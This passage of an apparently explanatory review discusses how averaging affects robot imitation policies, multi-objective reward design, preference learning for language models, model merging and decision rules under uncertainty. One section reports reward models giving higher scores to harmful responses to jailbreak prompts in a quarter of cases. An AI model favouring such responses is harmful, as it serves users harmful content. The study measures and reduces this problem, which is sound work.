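|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | no | no | no | 0.46 |
| Noise only | yes | no | no | 0.54 |
| Steps only | no | yes | no | 0.33 |
| Minimal iterative policy | yes | yes | no | 0.74 |
| Flow | yes | yes | yes | 0.66 |

The *minimal iterative policy* computes its action in two steps. The first step predicts an action, as in regression, and the second receives 0.9 times that prediction and corrects it. In training, the second step receives 0.9 times the demonstrated action plus 0.1 times random noise, and learns to recover the demonstrated action. This teaches it to repair small errors, including those made by the first step. The trained policy is deterministic, yet it performed about as well as flow across the benchmarks.

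The difference seems to show up once the robot has drifted slightly off course. On held-out demonstrations, regression, flow and the minimal policy made similar errors. When Pan and colleagues disturbed the robot, flow and the minimal policy stayed closer than regression to the range of expert actions in nearby situations. They call this *manifold adherence*. They say they cannot explain why repeated correction produces it, or prove that it causes the better performance on precise tasks.

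The minimal policy has no obvious protection against a real split between modes. If the experts split evenly between left and right at the tree, its first step would output 0, the centre of the trunk. The second step would then receive an input nine standard deviations from anything common in its training data, so nothing in training determines whether it would steer left, right or straight on. Pan and colleagues accept that regression collapses to the middle when experts really behave in two ways in the same state, but they claim that the popular benchmarks seldom contain such states.

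### Tasks with separate modes

Datres and colleagues built four simulated navigation tasks in which a point has to move around obstacles by one of 2, 4 or 16 routes. The policy receives one image at the start and must output the whole 60-step path from it. Regression failed every attempt on all four tasks because it always produced an average path. On the tasks with 2 and 4 routes, most of the policies that can represent several modes succeeded at least 88% of the time. On the two tasks with 16 routes, such policies used nearly all the routes but succeeded only 34 to 52% of the time.

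These tasks are close to the worst case for regression, because the starting image does not indicate which route a demonstrator took and the policy cannot correct its course along the way. A policy that receives new observations as it moves may drift slightly to one side and then follow the demonstrations from that side.

For this reason, an experiment that Datres and colleagues ran on a real surgical robot is more informative. The robot had to grasp a piece of bowel in a model abdomen without touching a sensitive region, which could represent a tumour. There was a safe place to grasp on either side of the region. They recorded 90 demonstrations, 45 for each side, and gave each policy 20 attempts. The policies chose new actions after every two steps, so they had many chances to correct mistakes.

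| Policy | Successful grasps | Grasps in the forbidden region |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 of 20 | 20 |
| Autoencoder that collapsed to one side | 17 of 20 | 2 |
| Flow | 19 of 20 | 1 |

The regression model aimed between the two safe places every time and grasped the tissue it was supposed to avoid. Datres and colleagues appear to have trained it on absolute error, which is no better than squared error at preventing this when there are 45 demonstrations on each side.

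The policy in the second row was a type of autoencoder that had lost one of the two demonstrated modes in training. It always went to the same side and still succeeded 85% of the time. Twenty attempts are too few to tell whether flow was better than this policy, but the contrast with regression is very unlikely to be due to chance. The robot could complete this task by avoiding the average, without reproducing both options. A second option would help if something blocked the first. Datres and colleagues make the same point about robot arms, where discarding one of two joint configurations can leave the arm stuck near an obstacle.

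The driving study by Machado and Antonelo is further evidence that averaging can hurt performance. On a benchmark with several valid actions for each observation, their diffusion policy, which also trains on a regression loss, had an error 85% lower than that of regression. The regression part helps the network learn useful features from images, and Machado and Antonelo discard it before the vehicle drives. The combined policy's error was about 10% lower than that of diffusion alone. So learning to predict the mean did no harm in this study, and may have helped, as long as the vehicle did not act on that prediction.

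### Counting modes in a dataset

Datres and colleagues also measured how often popular benchmarks contain a real choice between modes. Simply counting clusters of actions in similar situations would not work, because people may act differently when their situations differ slightly. Their method tries to separate these differences from real alternatives:

1. Pick a moment in one demonstration and find similar robot states in other demonstrations, taking at most one from each.
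2. Record the next 10 or 30 actions that followed each of these states, and compress each sequence into two numbers.
3. Fit a mixture of bell curves to the states and actions together, then use it to estimate which actions would follow from exactly the chosen state.
4. Draw 4,096 points from this estimate, move each one uphill to the nearest peak in probability, and count the peaks that attract at least 2.5% of the points.

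A broad or lopsided group of actions may need several bell curves to describe it but usually has only one peak, so it counts as one mode. On the four navigation tasks, where the true numbers were 2, 4, 16 and 16, the method found 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92. On the robot datasets, it gave these averages over up to 1,000 moments each:

| Dataset | Modes over the next 10 actions | Modes over the next 30 actions |
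|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Block pushing (UR3 robot) | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.47 | 2.27 |

The first five are standard simulation benchmarks, and researchers had used several of them to show that their policies could handle multiple modes. All five have averages close to 1. Regression was competitive on them, though not always the best policy. In block pushing, it moved an average of 1.99 of the 2 blocks to their targets, more than any of the alternatives. It also split its attempts almost evenly between the two orders, which fits Pan and colleagues' suggestion that a regression policy can switch between modes as its observations change.

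Modes can still matter when the average is near 1. If 95% of the moments in a task have one mode and 5% have two, the average is 1.05, but a robot that fails at one of those few moments may fail the whole task. Datres and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity may be concentrated at the start or at points where paths divide. The counts also depend somewhat on which states the method treats as similar. With a stricter limit on similarity, the kitchen average fell to exactly 1. Regression's good results on these benchmarks are therefore important additional evidence, because they suggest that any forks in the data rarely cause failures.

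### Why a generator may still act between modes

A policy that can represent several modes may still act between them. Suppose a generator turns one random number $u$, drawn from a standard bell curve, into a position at the tree. If some values of $u$ produce −1 and others +1, and the position changes continuously with $u$, then some values in between must produce positions inside the trunk.

How often this happens depends on how steep the generator is. Its *Lipschitz constant* $L$ is the most its output can change per unit change in $u$. The trunk is 1 unit wide, so the values of $u$ that lead into it fill an interval at least $1/L$ wide. If left and right are equally likely and the output moves steadily from one side to the other, this interval surrounds $u=0$, where random draws are most common. The chance of a crash is then at least about 20% for $L=2$, 4% for $L=10$ and 0.4% for $L=100$.

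Datres and colleagues prove a general version for any number of dimensions. Let $B$ be the probability that the policy acts outside every mode, $\Delta$ the smallest distance between two modes, and $N$ the number of modes that the policy chooses with a probability above some threshold $\tau$. Then

$$L\,B\;\ge\;(N-1)\,\frac{\Delta}{2}\,\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ is the point below which a share $\tau$ of its area lies. For a given steepness, more modes or wider gaps force the policy to produce more bad actions. Techniques that stabilise training by making a network smoother can therefore make the problem worse.

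In the navigation tasks, the ratio of the flow policy's steepness to the gap between routes was about 8 with 2 routes and 18 with 4, and the policy produced almost no invalid paths. With 16 routes, the ratio was only about 2 or 3, and more than half of the paths were invalid. This matches the theory, although tasks with 16 routes are probably harder for other reasons too. The flow policy's single grasp in the forbidden region might have had the same cause. Behavior Transformers can avoid the problem if each cluster contains only one mode, because picking a cluster is a jump rather than a continuous movement.

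A second kind of policy, the *conditional variational autoencoder*, can lose its modes altogether. It has an extra code, which can record in training whether the demonstrator went left or right. When the robot acts, it draws the code at random. Training penalizes the information in the code with weight $\beta$, and telling four equally common routes apart requires at least $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ nats. If $\beta$ is too high, the code ends up carrying no useful information, and the policy predicts one average path.

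This can happen quite suddenly. In the task with 4 routes, the autoencoder succeeded 94% of the time with $\beta=0.01$, 73% with 0.02 and never with 0.04. ACT, a popular robot policy of this type, uses a default weight of 10, which Datres and colleagues think probably leaves it with only one mode. The threshold varies between tasks and depends on how designers scale the loss, so the navigation results alone do not show that ACT fails in this way. But a generative policy does not necessarily avoid averaging.

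### What the two studies jointly show

The two studies disagree much less than their headline results suggest. Pan and colleagues show that flow's advantage on common benchmarks mostly has causes other than averaging. Datres and colleagues explain that averaging could hardly have been the main cause because those benchmarks have close to one mode. When demonstrators do choose between separate actions in the same situation, as in tissue grasping, averaging does cause failure, and the failure can be total. A designer therefore learns little from regression's success on Push-T or LIBERO about whether it would be safe in such situations.

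It is unclear how common such forks are in the large collections of real robot data that companies and laboratories now use. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports 2.4 million trajectories from 22 kinds of robot in Open X-Embodiment, more than a million from a single kind in AgiBot World, and 564 scenes in 52 buildings in DROID. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained robot model on the 130 tasks of LIBERO, and regression came within 5 percentage points of flow on each of the four groups of tasks they reported. But LIBERO is a simulation with an average of about 1.01 to 1.03 modes, so this result does not settle the question for real robot data.

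Either answer is plausible. Many operators with different habits should produce more conflicting actions, and more data make it more likely that two of them faced nearly the same situation. But greater variety in rooms and objects makes such near-repeats rarer, and spoken or written instructions can specify which of several goals the policy should pursue. AgiBot World's trained operators and strict checks may also make its demonstrations more uniform. Datres and colleagues leave the question to future work, as well as how to count modes when a robot's observations are mainly images. Their current method identifies similar situations by comparing the robot's position and joints, but two arms in the same pose may be facing entirely different objects.

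## Whether one average can serve several objectives or several people

Drivers who pass a tree on different sides share the goal of getting past it. Averaging is harder to justify when a designer has several objectives, or when the people who supply the training data want different things. The usual response to both problems is *scalarisation*, which combines scores on several objectives into one number. In linear scalarisation, the most common form, the designer gives each objective a weight and adds up the weighted scores.

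Suppose an agent has two objectives and can follow one of three policies, whose returns (total rewards on each objective) are (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). If the first objective has weight $w$ and the second has $1-w$, the policies score $1+8w$, $4$ and $9-8w$. The scores of the two extreme policies always add to 10, so one of them is at least 5 and the balanced policy never scores highest. A designer who raises $w$ in small steps sees the agent jump from (1, 9) to (9, 1) at $w=0.5$, and may conclude that no policy exists between them.

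Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe this blind spot in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* using two sets of policies. A policy is on the *Pareto front* if no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. It is on the *convex hull* only if it is best for some linear weighting. Among the three policies here, (4, 4) is on the Pareto front but not on the convex hull. Hayes and colleagues also criticise engineers who adjust a single reward until the agent's behaviour looks acceptable, because those engineers never see what other scalarisations would have produced. In one study on engaging a clutch quickly and smoothly, a single reward gave acceptable results, but a later team found better policies by trying several utility functions.

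However, there is a good defence of linear weights. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two extreme policies has a mean return of (5, 5), which is better than the balanced policy's (4, 4) on both objectives. If the agent may randomise and only mean returns matter, the designer loses nothing by overlooking the balanced policy. Hayes and colleagues note that mixtures of policies from the convex hull are enough in this case for any utility function that increases with every objective.

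### The utility of an average and the average utility

Suppose the designer wants balance and measures utility by multiplying the two returns. The order of averaging and multiplying now matters:

| Policy | Mean return | Utility of the mean return | Mean utility of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either extreme | (9, 1) or (1, 9) | 9 | 9 |
| Balanced | (4, 4) | 16 | 16 |
| Coin toss between extremes | (5, 5) | 25 | 9 |

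The coin toss looks best if the designer averages first, yet every run scores 9. If $R$ is the return of a run and $u$ the utility function, the two criteria are

$$\text{scalarised expected returns: } u(\mathbb{E}[R]),\qquad \text{expected scalarised returns: } \mathbb{E}[u(R)].$$

They agree whenever $u$ is linear. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with the same scores but takes the logarithm of the product.

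A patient who undergoes a treatment once has to live with one outcome, so expected scalarised returns is the right criterion. If the objectives are curing the illness and avoiding side effects, the patient should take the balanced treatment. Hayes and colleagues add that patients would probably object to doctors choosing medicines at random. Scalarised expected returns fits a company that runs a thousand delivery vehicles and cares about total deliveries and total energy saved, because it can run half the fleet each way and average close to (5, 5) per vehicle. But each customer waits for one vehicle, so a company that cares about individual customers needs expected scalarised returns too.

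The criteria also differ in how precisely the designer must specify utility. With scalarised expected returns, the product and its logarithm always select the same policy, because they rank mean returns identically. With expected scalarised returns, they can select different policies. For example, an even gamble between a run whose returns multiply to 1 and a run whose returns multiply to 36 has a mean product of 18.5, which beats the balanced policy's 16. But its mean logarithm is log 6, which is lower than the balanced policy's log 16. The Nash bargaining formula works like scalarised expected returns, so it can rank a coin toss for a whole donation as highly as a split.

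Both criteria make learning harder. Under scalarised expected returns, the value of an action depends on what the policy achieves on average everywhere else, so the agent cannot improve its decisions one at a time. Under expected scalarised returns, the agent must remember what it has already collected. If it has (2, 0) before choosing among the three options, the final products are 11, 24 and 27, so it should now choose (1, 9) instead of (4, 4). Kim and colleagues handle both difficulties in one method that learns from a fixed dataset. They apply one function to each run, average the results, and apply another function to the averages. A designer could use the first function to represent how each person feels about a single outcome and the second to represent balance between people.

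Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, argue that one problem may need utility applied at several timescales at once. Their third criterion applies utility at every step. This suits car impacts, where danger rises faster than force, so many light bumps do not add up to one severe crash. Their main example is a month's schedule for three workers who handle toxic substances. A worker's utility falls steeply around a daily dose of 25 and also falls around a monthly dose of 400. The most skilled worker absorbs about 17.5 a day on the most toxic task, which is safe each day but adds up to 525 over 30 days, above the monthly level.

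In simulations by Mertens and colleagues, the per-step criterion kept workers on the tasks that matched their skills. Expected scalarised returns led to a rotation that held everyone's monthly dose near 400 but sometimes exceeded the daily limit. Scalarised expected returns, the long-run criterion, protected the two more skilled workers at the expense of the third, and a method that multiplied all three utilities did so even more. The researchers had expected the long-run criterion to spread exposure evenly, and the shape of the utility function probably explains why it did not. A worker contributes nearly 1 when safe, 0.5 at the limit and nearly 0 far above it. Three workers at the limit therefore contribute 1.5 in total, while two safe workers and one badly exposed worker contribute almost 2. Adding utilities across people can thus sacrifice one person even when each utility function was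 meant to protect that person.

### What preference learning averages

Developers of language models combine different people's preferences when they use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. The developers then train a *reward model*, which gives each response a score, and train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The standard method uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that people prefer response $y$ to response $z$ with probability $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Each response has only one score, however much the annotators disagree.

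Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what the scores mean when the data leave out something that affects people's choices, such as who the annotator is or which of several instructions the annotator was following. They call this *hidden context*. They prove that the scores then rank responses by a voting rule called *Borda count*. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative.

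Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Assume unlimited data and a model that can give every response any score. Setting the derivative of the training loss with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma(r(y)-r(z))\;=\;\text{average over } z \text{ of } P(y \text{ preferred to } z).$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count of $y$. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

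Borda count can differ a lot from average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 point to 80% of students and +20 to the other 20%. Its average value is +3.2, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If it were worth only +2 to the 20%, the average would be −0.4, but every comparison would come out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Preference learning does recover it when the hidden differences act like random noise that is equally large for every response.

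They also show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile across people's rankings. Like variance voting between moral theories, this puts everyone on one scale and discards most of the information about how much each person has at stake. That gives less weight to a minority with urgent needs, but also to a minority with extreme demands.

Their experiment with language models used a public dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested how often each model gave the higher score to a harmful response to a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving:

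| Training data and method | Preferred the harmful response | Identified the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, a distribution of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, using the low end of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model with one score falls between the two specialised models on both measures, so it is a compromise rather than worse than either. Still, it preferred the harmful response for a quarter of the jailbreaks. The last two rows use *distributional preference learning*, in which the model predicts a range of scores for each response. A response that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range, and a cautious developer can judge it by the first percentile. This roughly halved the failures compared with a single score. The researchers tested only the reward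 models and did not train chatbots on them.

A range of scores for each response leaves out who gave which score. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues point out in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) that this matters when a task has several steps. Suppose one group values steps X, Y and Z at 1, 1 and 0, and an equally large group values them at 0, 0 and 1. The scores for every step range from 0 to 1, but doing X and Y gives the first group 2 points and the second none, while doing Y and Z gives each group 1.

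### A useful hedge or an empty compromise

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. Half the annotators rank them A, B, D, C and the other half C, B, D, A. Everyone prefers B to D, and every other pair splits the annotators evenly. The probability of beating a random alternative is therefore 2/3 for B, 1/2 for A and C, and 1/3 for D. The Bradley–Terry scores are about +0.53 for B, 0 for A and C, and −0.53 for D. If developers train a language model to maximise this score without restriction, it will always give response B.

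Without D, the three remaining responses tie at 1/2. B wins only because the dataset contains a response that everyone ranks below B. Replacing D with a near-copy of A that everyone ranks just below A would give A a Borda count of 2/3 and leave B and C at 1/2. So the winner depends on which inferior responses are in the data. Halpern and colleagues consider this a practical problem, because language models generate many near-copies of the same answer. They describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses that have many others close to them, though a designer must still decide which responses count as close.

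Borda count at least never ranks a response above one that everybody prefers to it. Halpern and colleagues report that this guarantee can fail for reward models that compute scores from a limited set of features. Such a model must fit all comparisons with the same few parameters, so it may get a unanimous comparison wrong to fit others better. A language model that maximises its score could then choose a response even though everybody prefers another available one.

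The rankings do not show whether B is any good. Suppose all annotators value their favourite at 10, D at 1 and their last choice at 0. If they value B at 9, it is an excellent hedge, because a coin toss between A and C would be worth only 5 on average to each of them. If they value B at 2, the coin toss is much better for both camps, and B may be a bland answer that is inoffensive but unhelpful. The rankings and the trained model are the same in both cases.

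The percentages are not even enough to identify the camps. If half the annotators ranked the responses B, D, A, C and the other half C, A, B, D, every pair would split exactly as before. B would then be the favourite of half the annotators rather than everybody's second choice.

To tell these cases apart, developers need to know how strongly people feel. They could ask whether annotators would rather have B or a coin toss between A and C. Halpern and colleagues review less direct methods. Under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, developers can learn the mix of types in the population from two comparisons per annotator, but not from one. Asking for the best of three responses also helps, and the time people take to choose may indicate how strong their preference is.

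Another option is to ask which responses are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 participants in Malaysia and 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged three responses to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more judges. Chua and colleagues argue that a training target with a single winner discards answers that people support. Asked when Malaysia became independent, for example, one person may accept 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, and another 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

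The 79% is less striking given how often participants accepted responses. They accepted 625 of 963, or 65%. If every judgment were an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have two or more majority-supported responses. The figure therefore shows that participants were fairly easy to satisfy, but not that they shared hidden agreements about particular answers. It does support the modest claim that forcing people to pick one winner makes their preferences look narrower than they are. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and they present the study as a diagnosis rather than an estimate for Malaysia as a whole.

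### How much average value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost by relying on comparisons. An alignment method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility the method's policy achieves. They assume that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows their own Bradley–Terry model, choosing $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where a higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices. At $\beta=5$, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

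If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.5 at $\beta=5$. To see why, suppose 20% of users value one special response at 1 and many ordinary responses at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and the ordinary ones at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses the special response, and the majority chooses an ordinary one only 62% of the time because it hardly cares. Overall, every pair splits almost exactly evenly. No method can find the special response except by luck, although its average utility is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08.

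Standard preference learning has a worse guarantee. When training can change the language model without restriction, the method's distortion grows at least linearly with $\beta$ and at most quadratically. At $\beta=5$, the upper bound is about 6.4. In practice, developers penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, a, b and c. The original model almost never produces c, so the real choice is between a and b. But nearly all comparisons involve c, so the scores of a and b depend on how often each beats c.

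Suppose $\beta=10$ and most users value a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, while one user in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Response b then beats c slightly more often than a does, because the few users who value b almost always choose it over c, while the majority choose a or b over c only by rare mistake. The trained model moves towards b, whose average utility is about 500 times lower than that of a. This requires a very lopsided dataset, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be if the comparisons come from the model's own typical responses. Their results are worst-case bounds and do not measure how much utility today's models lose.

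*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without the restriction. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy, and it does this without computing scores. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy randomises among the three. In the example with four responses, it never gives D but may give A, B or C in any proportions, and removing D changes nothing. The method therefore avoids choosing B for a bad reason, but it cannot determine whether B is a good hedge.

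### Several rewards instead of one

Developers can also keep the disagreement and decide later what to do with it. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) replace the single reward with a small weighted set of reward functions. If 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, then functions with about 70% of the weight should score it higher. They prove that the number of functions needed grows only in inverse proportion to the permitted mean squared error, although finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general. The method needs no information about who the annotators are, but it cannot recover the real groups among them, because different groupings can produce the same percentages.

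Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead search for a varied set of policies by treating each recorded preference as a separate objective. They shuffle the preferences and go through them in order, at each one keeping only the candidate policies that satisfy it, unless none do. Different shuffles put different people's preferences first, so repeating the selection preserves policies that suit different groups.

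Someone must still decide how a system with several rewards or policies should use them. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three aims. A system can present the range of views that people hold, follow a perspective that the user specifies, or give each answer as often as people in some population would. Following a specified perspective avoids the compromise only if the system knows what the user wants. Matching frequencies means choosing answers at random, which may suit a thousand requests for story ideas better than one request for medical advice. Matching the overall frequencies can also hide errors about particular groups. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model that swaps the groups still matches the overall 50%.

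### Averaging the weights of separately trained models

*Rewarded soups* (2023) proposes training a separate copy of one pretrained model on each reward and then averaging the copies' weights. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two copies, the merged model's weights are $(1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B$. A developer can then offer many trade-offs between the two rewards by changing $\lambda$, with no further training.

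The method relies on *linear mode connectivity*, meaning that performance stays high along the straight line between two sets of weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that fine-tuning both models from the same checkpoint helps because their weights stay closer together. For small changes in weights, a network's outputs change roughly in proportion, so averaging the weights has nearly the same effect as averaging the outputs.

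Whether that is desirable depends on the outputs. Suppose one language model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and another gives them 1%, 29% and 70%. These models output log-probabilities, up to a constant, and averaging those gives B a probability of about 63% and the others 18% each. The merged model is therefore most likely to produce the response that both models gave a moderate probability. If the two models are instead driving policies that output steering positions of −1 and +1, the same approximation gives the merged policy a position near 0, and the car hits the tree.

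Two studies report good results from merging models. In *Merge and Guide* (2025), merged value models, which steer a language model as it writes, earned at least the weighted sum of the rewards that the separate models earned. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), merged models that generate traffic movements also scored above the straight line between the original models' scores. A developer who chose one of the two originals at random could expect a score on that line, so these merged models pass the same test as a safe mean action, and a policy like (4, 4) would fail it.

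Two papers from 2026 are less encouraging. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* compares merging with picking the nearest model from a set trained at fixed weights for helpfulness and harmlessness. On average, merging came closer to models trained directly for the desired trade-off, with a combined gap of 1.14, compared with 1.69 for picking from a finely spaced set and 2.40 for a coarse one. But its reward was far off when helpfulness had a weight of 0.9, and the result comes from a single training run. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, merging a fine-tuned reward model with its original version did not improve on the fine-tuned model, though the aim was to preserve old abilities rather than to combine two objectives.

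The clearest failure is in *LEMUR* (2026), which merges two policies for a simulated running robot. The policies started with identical weights, and their teachers weighted the two objectives similarly, at 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.6, but no merged policy achieved an adequate return for both teachers. Identical starting weights are evidently not enough if the two policies then learn nearly everything separately. Because merging takes little compute, though, a developer can build models at several values of $\lambda$, test each one on every objective, and discard any that does worse than the models it came from.

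## How the decision procedures compare on the same three problems

Some developers can build several merged models and test each one, but most agents have to choose a decision procedure before they see any results. This section therefore compares the procedures on three earlier problems: the tree, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4; the miners; and the high-stakes choice, in which a theory with a credence of 0.01 gives option A a value of −10,000. In the miners problem, the rescuer's credences change from even odds to 0.51 for shaft A and 0.49 for shaft B, so that there is a most likely hypothesis to commit to.

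All the procedures so far rely on credences. Statisticians have developed two others that don't, for people who cannot assign a believable probability to each hypothesis.

### Maximin and minimax regret

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst value under any hypothesis is highest. *Minimax regret* means choosing the option that can fall short of the best one by the least. The *regret* of option $a$ under hypothesis $i$ is $V_i(a_i)-V_i(a)$, the same loss that value averaging minimises in expectation. In symbols, the rules are

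$$\text{maximin: }\max_a\,\min_i V_i(a),\qquad\text{minimax regret: }\min_a\,\max_i\big[V_i(a_i)-V_i(a)\big].$$

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin in 1950. Manski writes in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* that Wald thought it reasonable when the investigator has no prior probabilities. Others credit minimax regret to Leonard Savage, but Savage (1972) writes in *Foundations of Statistics* that Wald had more than foreshadowed it.

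Savage objected that maximin can make evidence useless. Suppose someone about to climb a ladder suspects it is defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one is worth −1 whether or not the old one is defective. Using the old one is worth 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective, so maximin favours buying. Suppose a free test gives the right answer 95% of the time. If the ladder is defective, a person who follows the test still gets hurt 5% of the time, and the average result is −1.45. That is worse than −1, so maximin favours buying a new ladder even when the test finds the old one sound.

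Minimax regret follows the test, because doing so has a regret of at most 0.45. Buying has a regret of 2 if the old ladder is sound, and using the old ladder has a regret of 9 if it is defective. Manski describes the same contrast in medicine. If doctors know how well an established treatment works but the success rate of a new one could be anything, maximin keeps the established treatment no matter how well the new one does in a trial, while minimax regret comes close to choosing whichever has the better record.

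Chernoff raised the main objection to minimax regret in 1954, which is that the rule's choice between two options can depend on a third that the agent does not take. Suppose the vehicle at the tree can only go left or stop, and stopping is worth 7 under both hypotheses. Going left has regrets of 0 and 1 and stopping has regrets of 3 and 0, so the vehicle goes left. If it can also go right, the best value under hypothesis 2 rises from 7 to 10. The largest regret is now 4 for left or right and 3 for stopping, so the vehicle stops. Savage compares this to a shopper who asks for a duck instead of a chicken after hearing that the butcher also has geese. He defends minimax regret only as a rule of thumb, but adds that the same change would not be strange in a banquet committee, which might switch from chicken to duck as a compromise once goose became available.

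This dependence on the menu causes more trouble when decisions come in sequence. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, point out that it is unclear whether forgone opportunities should stay on the menu. An agent that plans to stop at the tree may reach a point where it is too late to go right. If it then drops that option from its calculation, it will go left instead of stopping.

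Both rules also ignore credences even when the agent has them. A rescuer who is 99% sure the miners are in shaft A would still block neither shaft under either rule, saving 90 people instead of an expected 99. Savage considers minimax regret acceptable mainly when the largest possible loss is small and the agent's probabilities are vague.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends considering rules such as maximin and minimax regret for public policy, where credible probabilities are often missing, but adds that a planner can then call a choice reasonable, not optimal. Under minimax regret, a planner who can divide a population between two treatments does so. Suppose the survival rate is between 40 and 90% with surgery and between 50 and 70% with medication. Under maximin, everyone gets medication, because its worst survival rate is 50% and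 surgery's is 40%. If everyone must have the same treatment, minimax regret selects surgery, which can fall short of the better treatment by at most 30 points, while medication can fall short by 40. If the planner can divide the patients, 57% have surgery and 43% have medication, and the largest possible regret drops to about 17 points. This blend is safe because each patient receives one complete treatment and average survival changes in proportion to the shares.

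### Eight procedures side by side

The percentages in the table are chances of choosing an option. The last two rows leave out lotteries.

| Procedure | Tree | Miners | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action averaging | hits the tree | undefined | undefined |
| Value averaging | left | block neither | B |
| Value averaging after variance normalisation | left | block neither | A |
| Committing to the likeliest hypothesis | left | block shaft A | A |
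| Proportional chances voting, no negotiation | left 60%, right 40% | shaft A 51%, shaft B 49% | A 99%, B 1% |
| Proportional chances voting, with negotiation | left 60%, right 40% | block neither | A 99%, B 1% |
| Maximin | left or right | block neither | B |
| Minimax regret | left or right | block neither | B |

Only action averaging hits the tree, at −0.2. The other procedures avoid it because they either give the crash a very low value or execute an action that is best under some hypothesis. Normalising doesn't change the choice, since the two hypotheses assign the same three values in a different order and so have the same standard deviation. Left and right tie under maximin, with a worst value of 6, and under minimax regret, with a largest regret of 4. Negotiation doesn't break the tie either, because the two hypotheses' expected values for any lottery between left and right add up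 to 16, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount.

In the miners problem, action averaging is undefined because there is no specified action between blocking one shaft and blocking the other. A rescuer could put 51% of the sandbags at one shaft and 49% at the other, but that might save everyone or nobody. Value averaging gives expected numbers saved of 51 for blocking shaft A, 49 for blocking shaft B and 90 for blocking neither. The standard deviations are again equal, so normalising leaves the order unchanged.

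Committing to one hypothesis saves 39 fewer people in expectation than hedging. It is also unstable, since a shift of two percentage points in the rescuer's credence would move the sandbags to the other shaft. A lottery without negotiation saves about 50 people on average. If delegates negotiate and talks fail, they can expect 51 survivors under one hypothesis and 49 under the other, so both sides gain by agreeing to hedge.

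The procedures disagree most about the high-stakes example. Value averaging again selects B, so a theory with a credence of 1% determines the choice. Maximin and minimax regret also select B, and would do so even if the credence were one in a trillion, because neither weights the listed hypotheses by credence. Normalising selects A, which scores 0.98 to B's −0.98.

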